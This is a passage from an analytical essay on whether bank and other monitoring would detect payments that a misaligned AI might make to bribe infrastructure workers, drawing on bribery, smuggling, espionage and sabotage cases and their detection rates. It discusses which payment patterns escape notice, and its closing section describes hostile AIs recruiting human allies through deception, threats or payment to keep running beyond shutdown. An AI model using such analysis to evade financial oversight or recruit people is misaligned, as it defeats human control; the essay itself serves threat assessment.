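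A flaw in one firm's monitoring software can also affect other firms that rely on it. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, left most of its monitoring to the parent bank's system, which grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that, in a June 2026 case, the US securities regulator found that a known flaw in the scoring had gone unfixed for years and that Merrill had failed to file hundreds of reports. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings.

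These banks attracted attention because something had gone badly wrong, so they may be worse than average. But regulators took years to act against them, and other banks may have similar gaps that nobody has found yet.

A field experiment gives a less selective picture, although it tested account opening, not payment monitoring. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early version of the study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up twelve real companies in different countries and used them to request corporate accounts by email from 12,000 banks and other financial firms worldwide. They randomly varied which company the email came from, how risky the request looked by regulators' standards, and how much business it promised, from $500,000 to $30 million.

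International rules call for banks to be more careful with riskier customers, so banks should have offered fewer accounts to companies from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion. The early version found that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk", which surprised the scholars the researchers had asked to predict the results. Offering banks sixty times as much business made no significant difference either, so greed does not seem to explain their insensitivity to risk.

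The published article, *Banking Bad?* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025), covers more than 15,000 emails to roughly 5,000 internationally connected banks and reports less dramatic results. Riskier companies received somewhat fewer offers, and banks' compliance with customer-identification rules also changed, but both effects were small. Promised revenue again had no measurable effect.

Findley and colleagues think that bank staff follow standard scripts. An employee who receives a request sends the usual reply and list of documents without judging how risky the company is. Following a script takes little work and is easy to defend to an inspector, but it works badly against a risk that the script does not cover.

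The banks made their offers by email, before any account was opened, and some might have become more careful once the documents arrived. The experiment also did not test how they would have monitored the payments afterwards. The result is still discouraging for the technician's case, because the company that pays him needs an account somewhere, and the experiment suggests that looking risky would lose it only a few offers.

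### Which problems come from watching everyone

The rarity of illicit payments is a problem because banks screen large numbers of customers. The same software would produce a smaller share of false alarms in a group where bribes were more common. Each bank also sees only some of the payments, because customers are divided among competing institutions. Someone monitoring a particular port could start with the people who work there, wherever they bank, but would need a legal way to see their accounts.

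Over-reporting depends on who bears the cost of investigating false alarms. Banks can pass their doubtful cases to the government at little cost. A port's security office that had to investigate its own alerts at its own expense would have a reason to be selective. If it could send every alert to the police and was blamed only for the cases it missed, it would have the same incentive as a bank to over-report.

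The lack of feedback could be an even bigger problem when monitoring a small group. A bank with millions of customers will see some proven cases of fraud and laundering, but a port may go years without confirming a single bribe. Its security office would have little to train a model on, and could not easily tell whether a year without alerts meant that nobody had taken a bribe or that its checks did not work.

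Neglect and corruption can affect any kind of monitoring. A security office has a limited budget, and its checks can go out of date as TD Bank's did. Its staff can also take bribes, and someone willing to bribe a crane technician may also try to bribe the person who checks the technician's finances.

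## How bribes have come to light

According to the third premise, an AI's payments to infrastructure workers are no easier to notice than illicit payments in general. The low interception rates that the sceptical argument relies on are averages over all criminal money, much of which comes from drug sales and fraud. A bribe to a port worker is a different kind of payment, so banks might notice it more or less often than average.

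### Whether bribes belong in the same average

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Criminal money as a whole is a poor reference class for bribes, because bribes may be too small a part of it to affect the average much. Suppose bribes make up 1% of criminal money and banks flag 10% of the rest. If banks flagged no bribes, they would flag 9.9% of all criminal money. If they flagged every bribe, they would flag 10.9%. Someone who knew only that the average was about 10% could therefore infer almost nothing about how often banks flag bribes.

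Bribes also differ from most of the money in that average. A drug dealer launders cash to hide a crime that has already happened, and a bank may notice the cash or ask what business produced it. A bribe pays for something the worker has not done yet, and the money may come from ordinary sales or savings, in which case a bank that checks its origin will find nothing wrong.

Complaints about bribery are also rare. Victims of online fraud often call their bank, but bribery seldom has an obvious victim, and both the payer and the recipient want to keep it secret.

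In other ways, a bribe could be easier to notice. A launderer can spread money over many accounts and choose who holds them, but a bribe has to reach a particular person, whose bank usually knows his job and wage. An extra $8,000 stands out more in the crane technician's account than in a restaurant's. There are arguments on both sides, so the better test is how people have discovered bribes.

### Foreign bribery

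Some of the most detailed figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It oversees a treaty whose parties, 43 countries in 2017, must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. The OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) examines 263 schemes that reached a final outcome, such as a conviction or a settlement, between 1999 and June 2017, and tries to establish how the authorities first heard of each one.

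| How the authorities first heard | Share of schemes |
|---|---|
| The company reported itself | 22% |
| Another country asked for legal help | 7% |
| An FIU | 2% |
| The media | 2% |
| A whistleblower | 2% |
| Police work | 2% |
| An investigation into another crime | 2% |
| An international organisation | 2% |
| Tax authorities, embassies, civil lawsuits and oil-for-food cases | 1% each |
| Unknown | 55% |

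FIU reports started only six of the 263 cases. The OECD calls these statistics "somewhat disappointing", because foreign bribery often involves money laundering and banks could be expected to come across it regularly.

The 2% is uncertain because the source of a large share of cases is unknown. FIUs started 5% of the roughly 118 cases with a known source. The share would be higher if FIUs had also started many of the unknown cases. Some countries keep their sources confidential, which could hide bank reports as well as informants. OECD's *The Role of Whistleblowers in the Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) warns that its count of whistleblower cases comes from public documents, and that strict confidentiality rules stop some countries from linking whistleblowers to finished cases.

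About half of the bribery schemes with a known source of detection came to light because companies reported themselves. NAVEX Global's *Pinpointing Your International Bribery Risks* summarises an earlier OECD study, in which 31% of self-reporting companies had found the problem through an internal audit and 28% while checking a business during a merger or takeover. These companies could search their own accounts and hope for a lighter penalty if they confessed.

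Someone secretly bribing port workers is unlikely to report themselves. Excluding self-reports, financial intelligence units account for about a tenth of the cases with a known source, though the number of cases they account for is still six.

The categories also overlap. In one British case, Standard Bank's lawyers reported a suspected bribe in Tanzania to the predecessor of the National Crime Agency, and six days later to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery. The OECD counts this as a self-report, but notes that a report may not be truly voluntary if money laundering law requires the company or its advisers to make it.

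### What made payments visible to FIUs

OECD lists 14 examples of transactions that helped FIUs detect foreign bribery. They come from Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland, and five of them show what banks and FIUs noticed:

| Country | Transaction | What looked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Transfers to a civil servant | The recipient awarded public contracts, subsidies or permits |
| France | Several transfers of €100,000 to a private account | They were sudden and had no economic explanation |
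| France | $3 million from a company to a private person in a high-risk country | The company said its contract forbade it to explain |
| Switzerland | Payments from one property company to another | The recipient belonged to relatives of a politician who had helped the payer get planning permission |
| Switzerland | Large payments to a construction company | Its contracts for a gas pipeline were forged, and nobody was building one |

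Every amount on the list is at least €100,000, more than ten times what the technician received. Several of the examples also involve someone powerful. Banks must look closely at "politically exposed persons", such as ministers, senior judges and the heads of state companies, and find out where their money comes from. FATF's definition excludes middle-ranking and junior staff, so banks' closest check for corruption does not apply to a crane technician, even at a state-owned port.

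In some cases, journalists found the story before the bank did. A Swiss bank asked a foreign businessman to explain a large incoming payment, and he cancelled it. The bank then found recent press articles that linked him to a major corruption scandal. Another Swiss bank learned from a newspaper that a client, a former minister in South America, was suspected of taking bribes from a construction company. The bank reports were useful in both cases, but a newspaper is unlikely to write about the technician before he is caught.

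Bribes can also be hard to recognise in the reports that banks do file. According to Europol figures cited by the OECD, only 4% of the suspicious transaction reports that FIUs in the European Union received concerned corruption. The true share may be higher, because a bank can report a payment it cannot explain without realising that it is a bribe.

### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Switzerland's experience suggests that bank reports can expose far more than 2% of cases. In 2016, reports from the Swiss FIU led to 60% of the proceedings that the authorities opened for bribing foreign officials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Swiss one covers newly opened proceedings instead of finished cases, and Swiss law defines the crime more broadly. Swiss banks also manage a lot of foreign wealth, so bribes to foreign officials are more likely to pass through them.

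The 60% may be high partly because there were few other sources of cases. Swiss law gave whistleblowers so little protection that they risked prosecution or retaliation. National Law Review reports that an OECD examination found no foreign bribery case that a whistleblower had brought to Swiss prosecutors. Without cases from whistleblowers, other sources make up a larger share of the total, even if they find no more cases themselves.

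Britain also has a large financial centre, but the OECD's *UK Phase 4 Report*, adopted in March 2017, found no record of any Serious Fraud Office foreign bribery investigation that had begun with information from the UK's financial intelligence unit (FIU). The FIU had received more than 380,000 suspicious activity reports in 2014/15. The examiners called the lack of cases "a source of great concern".

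The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) learned of its cases from people outside the agency. A whistleblower's internet posts led to the Rolls-Royce investigation, which became the largest foreign bribery case in British history. A member of the public alerted the authorities to Smith & Ouzman, a printing company that had paid about £395,000 in bribes in Kenya and Mauritania.

Every day, the British FIU searched new reports for around 100 keywords related to bribery, corruption and politically exposed persons, and staff read the reports that matched. Between June 2015 and October 2016, it sent 130 reports specifically about bribery to the National Crime Agency's corruption unit. That was about one in 4,000 of the reports it received, assuming they kept arriving at the 2014/15 rate. A keyword search finds a report only if the bank already suspects bribery or happens to use one of the words, so it might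 miss a report about an unexplained consulting fee to a technician.

A bank report may still have started an SFO case without being recorded as its source. The examiners also told the UK to improve its records of where cases come from, especially within the SFO. OECD's *United Kingdom Phase 4* (2021), which reissues a 2019 review with updates, says that suspicious activity reports had led the National Crime Agency to two foreign bribery cases since the 2017 evaluation. That is a small number but not a trivial share, since the agency had 12 foreign bribery investigations under way with prosecutors at the time of the 2019 review.

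### Corruption cases that FIUs did expose

The anti-corruption group Transparency International is more optimistic about financial intelligence. *Connecting the Dots* (Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam, 2026) examines financial intelligence units in 20 countries and describes several major successes.

The Chilean case is the most encouraging for catching bribed workers. A police officer was spending more than his income could explain. The FIU's analysis of the discrepancy grew into an investigation of corruption throughout a public institution, and courts eventually convicted more than 100 people. A police officer, like the technician, has a known salary, so investigators can compare it with his spending without having to recognise the corrupt payment. The Serious Fraud Office and its partners list a similar warning sign, a property portfolio out of proportion to the owner's income.

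In France, people bribed a mayor by giving money to local sports organisations. Each payment looked legitimate by itself, and the scheme became visible only when the financial intelligence unit (FIU) connected several accounts, payment routes and recipients. In Nigeria, the FIU helped investigators follow embezzled money through offshore companies and recover $50 million.

Two of these three cases depended on information a single bank would not have had. The French FIU combined accounts, and the Nigerian investigators needed help from other countries. Comparing income with spending can also require tax records, which only eight of the 20 FIUs could look up directly.

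Transparency International wants governments to give FIUs more power and money, and Freigang and colleagues picked these cases to show what FIUs can do. The cases prove that financial intelligence can expose corruption, including by people on ordinary salaries, but they don't show how often it does.

The study also found that investigators use financial intelligence much more when they have asked for it. In some countries, they used up to 97% of the information they had requested, but as little as 3% of what the FIU sent them unprompted. Both kinds come from the same data. Freigang and colleagues suggest that police lack the staff and tools to pick out good leads, and that some FIUs send them too much weak material.

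The low figure matters more for a worker whom nobody suspects yet, because nobody will have requested the report that reveals him. In a country near the bottom of that range, even if the FIU correctly identified the bribe, the police would probably do nothing.

### Fraud and corruption at work

Employers can discover corrupt staff without help from banks. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

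Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data, by banks or anyone else, exposed at most 5%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Banks and other financial institutions supplied 3% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 1% of all the frauds.

A colleague may notice that a crane technician has moved the wrong container or swapped shifts for no good reason, while his bank sees only the $8,000. So tips could work well against bribery if colleagues know what to look for and feel safe reporting it.

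However, most of ACFE's cases differ from the technician's. Corruption, which includes bribes, kickbacks and conflicts of interest, played a part in 45% of them, but only 8% involved corruption alone. Nearly all the others also involved theft or misuse of the employer's property. Theft leaves gaps in the accounts or the stockroom that an auditor can find. If the technician moves a container for an outsider, his employer may lose nothing, and its accounts may balance.

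Detection is also slow. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it. Frauds that automated monitoring exposed had typically lasted seven months, and those that the police reported to the employer had lasted 24. Automated monitoring caught few cases but caught them relatively quickly, perhaps because the schemes were simple or because the systems run all the time. Even seven months is too slow to stop a worker who has to do only one thing for the money.

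ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Like a look-back rate, this figure covers only known offenders, and it doesn't measure how many honest colleagues showed the same signs. If two of a port's 2,000 workers had taken bribes, and a sign appeared in 84% of bribed workers and 10% of the rest, about 200 people would show it, of whom at most two had taken a bribe.

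### Bribed port workers

The closest known parallel to bribing infrastructure workers is the cocaine trade through European ports, especially Antwerp and Rotterdam. Smugglers hide drugs in a legitimate shipping container and need someone inside the port to help get them out. A crane driver or planner can put the container where a waiting crew can reach it, and a guard can let the crew in.

An office worker can help smugglers without going near the container. Shipping companies release a container to whoever presents the right code, so a worker who looks up the code and sells it lets the smugglers send their own driver. Europol's 2023 report on criminal networks in EU ports estimated that smugglers had moved at least 200 tonnes of drugs through Antwerp and Rotterdam with stolen codes.

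Cocaine gangs have commonly paid bribes of tens of thousands of euros for help with a single container. A worker who took €50,000 would have to hide more than many people take home in a year, and buying a new car might expose him, as spending exposed the Chilean police officer. The technician could spend his $8,000 on a family holiday without anyone wondering where it came from. The gangs can also pay in cash, which may never reach a bank.

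Police learned about much of this corruption from the smugglers' own messages. French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, in 2020. Belgian, Dutch and French police had broken into a larger network, Sky ECC, by early 2021. Criminals thought nobody else could read their messages, so they discussed bribes, prices and container numbers openly. Prosecutors used Sky ECC messages against a Dutch hacker who got into an Antwerp terminal's computers after an employee there plugged in a USB stick.

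This was a major success for the police, but it came from breaking into tools that many criminals shared. Police might have learned nothing about a payer who contacted workers another way. They also read many of the messages only after the drugs had left the port.

### Why known cases don't give a detection rate

The OECD and the fraud examiners count how people discovered the schemes that they did discover. Nobody can work out from such counts how many schemes remain hidden. Two invented countries show how much this matters:

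| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| All bribery schemes | 125 | 10,000 |
| Discovered through tips | 60 | 60 |
| Discovered through audits | 35 | 35 |
| Discovered through bank reports | 5 | 5 |
| Never discovered | 25 | 9,900 |
| Share of all schemes discovered | 80% | 1% |
| Share discovered through bank reports | 4% | 0.05% |

Researchers in both countries would publish the same breakdown: 60% tips, 35% audits and 5% bank reports. Yet a bribed worker would probably be caught in Country A but not in Country B. The breakdown doesn't show that bank reports expose 80 times as large a share of the schemes in Country A as in Country B.

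Bank monitoring could also detect more schemes than the 5% figure implies. In Country A, banks might have filed reports on 50 of the 100 known schemes, but a colleague or an auditor might have reported 45 of those first. The banks would then have flagged at least 40% of all schemes, though most of their reports would have changed nothing.

Known cases also overrepresent places that look for bribery. According to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), 16 of the 46 parties to its treaty had not reported any convictions or penalties for foreign bribery by the end of 2024. A breakdown of finished cases therefore includes none from those countries, however much their companies bribe. Employers also referred only 54% of the workplace cases in ACFE's data to law enforcement, and some of those that did not refer cases feared bad publicity.

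Properly testing the third premise, that bribes are no easier to notice than illicit payments in general, would require a detection rate for each, and neither exists. The FBI figures discussed earlier are a rough substitute. They show that bank reports were linked to a smaller share of the FBI's public corruption investigations than of its investigations into drugs or complex financial crime. This fits the premise, although the FBI may also find corruption cases in ways that make a linked report less likely. The OECD and British evidence also fits the premise, but the evidence from Switzerland and Chile is a reason not to treat it as a general rule.

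The seized phone messages could provide a fairer test, because police identified the bribed port workers from what smugglers wrote, not from a report by a bank or a colleague. Investigators could check how many of those workers had a suspicious transaction report on file before police read the messages. The resulting look-back rate would have much less of the usual bias, but it would cover only workers whose paymasters used those phones, and many of those workers probably took cash.

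## Payments to spies, saboteurs and terrorists

Companies and smugglers usually pay bribes to make money. Intelligence services and terrorist groups pay people to betray secrets or cause damage, which may be closer to what a misaligned AI would want from a crane technician. Their payments therefore provide another test of the third premise, about how easy an AI's payments would be to notice. Official inquiries have published some of the bank records in detail, so we can trace the payments and see where they could have been caught.

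### The September 11 attacks

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used ordinary American banks for up to 19 months before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff study *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* puts the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of this went through the hijackers' US bank accounts.

About $130,000 arrived by wire. Most of it came from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and made six transfers between April and September 2000. The smallest were $5,000 and the last was $70,000. The plot's leader was unhappy about the last transfer because he thought its size would alert the security services. Ali was not worried, since computer companies in Dubai often moved that much, and nobody questioned the transfer.

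The hijackers opened accounts in their own names with their own passports. They made a few large deposits, followed by many small withdrawals and card payments, much as foreign students do. One bank, SunTrust, did become suspicious. In June 2001, a Florida branch refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for one of the hijackers because his documents showed different addresses and the signature looked wrong. SunTrust told its other branches to watch the account for fraud, but it had no evidence of a crime and did not contact the government.

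No bank filed a SAR on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The Commission's staff concluded that, even with hindsight, no bank should have. This is debatable for the $70,000, which was almost nine times the technician's $8,000 and went to an account shared by two flight students. A bank today might well get an alert about it, but an analyst investigating the alert would find two foreign students with tuition to pay and could reasonably dismiss it.

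The FBI later looked for common features in the hijackers' banking. They had visited banks in groups, called themselves students, spent heavily on flight schools and air fares, and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. A bank could use this profile to find another plot just like the first, but probably not a different one. A group of large New York banks spent two years working with investigators to develop a general financial profile of terrorist operatives, and concluded that it could not be done.

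The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* explains why. Launderers often have to move large sums that don't fit their apparent business, and banks are well placed to notice the mismatch. A terrorist cell needs much less money, mostly for rent, travel and food, so its payments look like anyone else's. The staff thought bank reporting worked poorly against terrorist financing but reasonably well against laundering, a more favorable assessment of laundering controls than the interception rates suggest. If they are right, payments to operatives are even harder to notice than the third premise requires.

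However, the hijackers were volunteers, and al-Qaeda covered their expenses. They lived cheaply and sent about $26,000 back just before the attacks. A bribed worker wants the money for himself, so he is more likely to spend it in ways that other people notice.

The hijackers' bank records would have been very useful to an investigator who already had a suspect's name. Before the attacks, the government suspected two of the men, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, of working for al-Qaeda inside the country. Each had an account in his own name at a small bank in New Jersey. They paid for hotel rooms by debit card, and on 27 August al-Hazmi used his to buy tickets for one of the hijacked flights. Shared addresses and purchases linked them to the other three hijackers on that flight.

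But the FBI had no quick way to search thousands of banks, and few agents would have thought of trying. FinCEN created its system for asking banks nationwide about a named suspect after the attacks. In one terrorism investigation, agents found two accounts by conventional methods and another 19 through the new system.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, left a much more suspicious trail than the hijackers. He sold secrets to the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, and then to its Russian successor from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He may have received about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

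The KGB paid Ames in cash, usually $20,000 to $50,000 at a time. In the United States, he generally kept each deposit below $10,000 to avoid automatic cash reports. While he worked in Rome, he carried cash to Zurich and put at least $950,000 into two Swiss accounts. In 1989 he bought a $540,000 house in Virginia without a mortgage, on a salary of less than $70,000 a year. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, more than four times his take-home pay.

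In 1985 and 1986, the CIA learned that the KGB was arresting the agency's Soviet sources one after another. But it did not get its first lead to Ames until November 1989, from a colleague who noticed that he was living beyond his means. The colleague also knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that his wife's family was not rich.

A CIA investigator then requested government records of Ames's cash transactions. In January 1990, the Treasury sent three records: deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 after he returned from Rome. Ames made the first deposit in the year he began spying, but the CIA did not see the Treasury's record of it for at least four years.

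The inquiry then stalled when the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over. On his return, the CIA gave him other leads to follow. When he asked for a full background check in December 1990, security staff found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. They did not ask Ames's other banks for records, and officials said later that they had not known they legally could. Ames passed a lie-detector test in April 1991. In July, a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well off. Investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

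Investigators returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992, this time with records from banks and credit card companies. Ames and his wife had been charging as much as $30,000 a month to their cards. His accounts had received about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash that his salary could not explain. Many of the deposits were made around the time of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. A bank could not have discovered this connection, because it had no record of the meetings.

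Ames's bank had also become suspicious of his deposits. Dominion Bank of Virginia filed at least two reports about cash deposits of less than $10,000 each, according to unnamed government sources cited in the Roanoke Times' *Spy Suspect's Sums Worried Bank, Not CIA* (1994). The same sources said that the CIA never asked the Internal Revenue Service for the reports. This is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's account of the request that produced three Treasury records. One possible explanation is that Dominion filed its reports after January 1990. *Suspicious Transaction Reports*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that the Treasury changed the cash report form in 1990 so that banks could use it for suspicious transactions of any size.

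CIA director James Woolsey said in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA to Require All Employees to File Financial Reports* that the agency sometimes avoided asking banks about a suspect. The law required banks to tell customers about official inquiries, which could have alerted the suspect. Woolsey also admitted that the agency had given too little attention to financial data.

An earlier false alarm shows why a suspicious lifestyle is hard to interpret. In 1988, a CIA employee reported that another officer in Ames's division was spending far more than his or her salary. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the lost cases. It found that the officer's spouse had inherited the money. Ames gave a similar explanation, falsely claiming that his money came from his wife's family.

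Even a perfect bank report would have come too late to prevent the worst damage. Ames received his first $50,000 on 17 May 1985. On 13 June, 27 days later, he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten important sources. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he betrayed. Under today's rules, a bank that became suspicious on the day of the payment would have had three days left to file when he handed over the documents. A faster investigation could still have limited the later damage, since Ames went on spying for almost four years after the CIA received the Treasury records.

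### Small payments to American servicemen

Three recent American cases involve much smaller sums. In August 2025, a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor on an amphibious assault ship, of espionage. Prosecutors had accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, about 1/200 of what Ames may have received. A court sentenced him to 200 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

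Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance, received $42,000 and shared at least 92 sensitive documents, according to The New Arab's *US soldier jailed for selling defense secrets to China*. That is about $460 per document.

The payments to another sailor, Wenheng Zhao, are the most useful comparison with instalments to the technician. Radio Free Asia's *US Navy sailor jailed for working with Chinese spy* reports that he accepted at least $14,866 in 14 payments between August 2021 and May 2023. They averaged $1,062, roughly the size of a rent payment or help from a relative. The total was well above the $5,000 at which an American bank must report suspicious activity, but a bank would reach that figure only by connecting several payments.

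If each of the 14 payments had an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be about 13%. With a 10% chance per payment, it would be 77%. Both figures are probably too high, since payments in one scheme tend to be alike.

Small sums are also harder for colleagues to notice. Ames bought a house and two Jaguars, but $15,000 spread over 21 months would barely change how a sailor lives. Government checks on people with security clearances might detect such payments better than a bank can, because they can combine financial records with knowledge of what a person has access to.

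### Russian sabotage in Europe

These spies all had access to secrets. Russian intelligence services also pay strangers to carry out simple acts of sabotage in Europe, often without meeting them. This is the closest existing parallel to an AI that recruits people remotely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

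RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from a British defence think tank, compares this system to gig work. Handlers recruit people through messaging apps such as Telegram, give them a single task and treat them as disposable. Several participants at a workshop RUSI held in November 2025 had posed as recruits. The recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, did not check them, and sent a list of tasks to choose from. Some real recruits did not know what their task was for.

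Handlers offered recruits a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to install a camera, and up to $10,000 to commit murder. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. But several saboteurs never received what they were promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000, so no money changed hands that a bank could have flagged.

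Cryptocurrency is the most common payment method. Handlers also use cash couriers, lawyers and the bank accounts of acquaintances. The crypto payments are usually simple and can leave a clear trail. In one case attributed to Russian military intelligence, three saboteurs each received about $1,000 from the same broker's wallet, the crypto equivalent of an account. If investigators had known about that wallet early enough, they could have watched it for payments to other recruits.

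Authorities typically identify handlers' crypto wallets only after making arrests, according to RUSI's paper. Recruits can turn the crypto into cash at informal exchange desks that require little or no identification. One workshop participant had found 15 such businesses on a single street in Toronto.

The case of Laken Pavan, a Canadian who was 17 at the time, shows that the money trail may contribute little to an arrest. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, Reuters, 2025) reconstructs the case from more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, recruited Pavan in occupied Donetsk in the spring of 2024. He said they threatened to kill him if he refused and promised him citizenship and a flat if he agreed. They gave him $2,000 in cash and sent him to Europe to take photographs.

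Pavan soon ran short of money in Copenhagen. After he had asked for money for days, his handler sent him just over $500 in bitcoin, in two payments on 20 and 21 May. He could not find a bitcoin cash machine in Denmark, so he flew to Warsaw, where he expected to cash out more easily. Within a couple of days, drunk and frightened, he asked a hotel receptionist to call the police, and he confessed when they arrived. He later pleaded guilty to helping Russian intelligence and received a 20-month sentence. The court documents contain no sign that he passed on anything sensitive.

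Blockchain analysts later used wallet addresses from the court documents to trace the bitcoin for Reuters, back through several wallets to one that had handled about $600 million since June 2022. Reuters could not find out who owned that wallet. A former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau warned that payment patterns alone were not enough to attribute the wallets to Russian intelligence.

The two accounts differ on how carefully the FSB hid the payments. RUSI's paper says that nobody used mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where they came from. One firm that Saito and colleagues consulted described a "structured laundering pattern" in which the money was split and combined with larger sums. Both could be true if the money passed through several wallets but no mixing service. Either way, the payments could be traced once Pavan had supplied a starting point.

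RUSI recommends better identity checks at small exchanges, faster freezing of wallets, and closer cooperation between the authorities and the firms that trace crypto. It also suggests that cash desks should have fixed or auditable wallet addresses, because they can change them in a few clicks. These measures could make it much easier to find a handler's other recruits after one arrest. They would do less to find the first recruit, because a $500 payment from an unknown wallet looks like any other small payment from a stranger.

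RUSI also proposes rewarding people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious offers of money. That might help more with the first discovery, because a handler who approaches many strangers has to trust all of them to keep quiet, including those who refuse. RUSI doesn't estimate how well any of its proposals would work.

### When a bank report came first

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Initiates Material Support of Terrorism Investigation* describes an FBI case that began when a bank reported overseas transactions worth millions of dollars. The parties included an American company and a money services business in the Middle East. The bank did not need a tip about a particular suspect to become concerned, because the parties were in very different lines of business and moved the money in an unorthodox way.

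This case fits the Commission staff's view that banks are better at spotting large sums that don't match a customer's business. It also suggests that a scheme with many recruits has a weak point, because even if the payments to individual workers are small, the payer might first have to put a large sum into one company's account. That company's bank would be more likely to notice than the workers' banks.

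FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Leads to Arrest and Conviction of U.S. Government Employee* describes how a bank's report also exposed a federal accountant. The bank noticed that a supposed business account had no business activity. The only deposits were US Treasury cheques, and most of the money was withdrawn in cash. The case came from one of the teams that review suspicious activity reports, and the accountant pleaded guilty to theft of public money and money laundering.

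The accountant's case is good evidence that investigators can pick out a useful report without already having a name. But the accountant was stealing from the government, and the Treasury cheques showed who the victim was. A consulting fee from an unknown company would give a review team much less evidence.

Financial records can also help prevent harm when the first lead comes from elsewhere. After September 2001, the FBI arranged to get transaction data from banks quickly in emergencies. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that this arrangement helped the FBI locate terrorist operatives in a foreign country and prevent attacks there on several occasions.

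In the Ames case, money was the most useful evidence for narrowing down the suspects. Investigators had identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention. Ames was the only one whose finances they examined, because only he had known unexplained wealth. His bank records brought their attention back to him after a misleading lie-detector test.

Monitoring also forced Ames to split up deposits, carry cash across borders and invent a rich family. In 1992 he complained to his handlers about having to collect cash in Caracas and asked for a safer way to receive large amounts. These difficulties did not stop him, but they might deter someone less determined. The Commission's staff considered the deterrent value of monitoring significant, though impossible to measure.

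Examples of bank reports that exposed a spy or saboteur are harder to find. This is weak evidence that none exist, because intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide how they catch people. But FinCEN has good reasons to publicise its successes, so its two cases prove that a bank report can come first, not that it often does.

The third premise therefore looks plausible for small payments to individuals, which seem at least as hard for a bank to notice as other illicit payments. It is less plausible for large transfers that fund a scheme and for workers who spend conspicuously.

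### How far each money trail got

The cases in the table were chosen because they are well documented. They include only schemes that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate how often banks or investigators catch such payments.

| Case | Trace existed | Trace reported | Trace read in time | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 hijackers | Yes, about $300,000 in US accounts | No, only a fraud alert inside one bank | No | Intelligence on two of the hijackers, which did not lead to them in time |
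| Aldrich Ames | Yes, cash deposits, wires and heavy spending | Yes | No, the CIA received the first records in 1990 and the FBI arrested him in 1994 | The loss of Soviet sources, then a colleague's tip about his wealth |
| Laken Pavan | Yes, two bitcoin payments | No known report | No, analysts traced the payments after his arrest | His own confession |
| Terrorism support investigation | Yes, transfers worth millions of dollars | Yes | The FBI read the report and opened an investigation | The bank's report |
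| Federal accountant | Yes, Treasury cheques and cash withdrawals | Yes | In time for a conviction, but after the thefts had begun | The bank's report |

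## How a payment from an AI would differ

People planned all the schemes described so far and sent the money. There is no publicly known case of an AI bribing an infrastructure worker, so the third premise cannot be tested directly. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from tests of what AI systems can do with money and from the first services that let them hire people.

### Why an AI might pay people

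In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain itself and grow without human labour. Such an AI could still repair its equipment and run its power plants if a plague killed everyone. An AI that is not self-sufficient still needs human labour.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, considers how hostile AIs might recruit human allies. They could use deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the AIs could run without anyone switching them off. In return, the AIs could give them valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money. This amounts to payment for help, though Karnofsky does not call it bribery.

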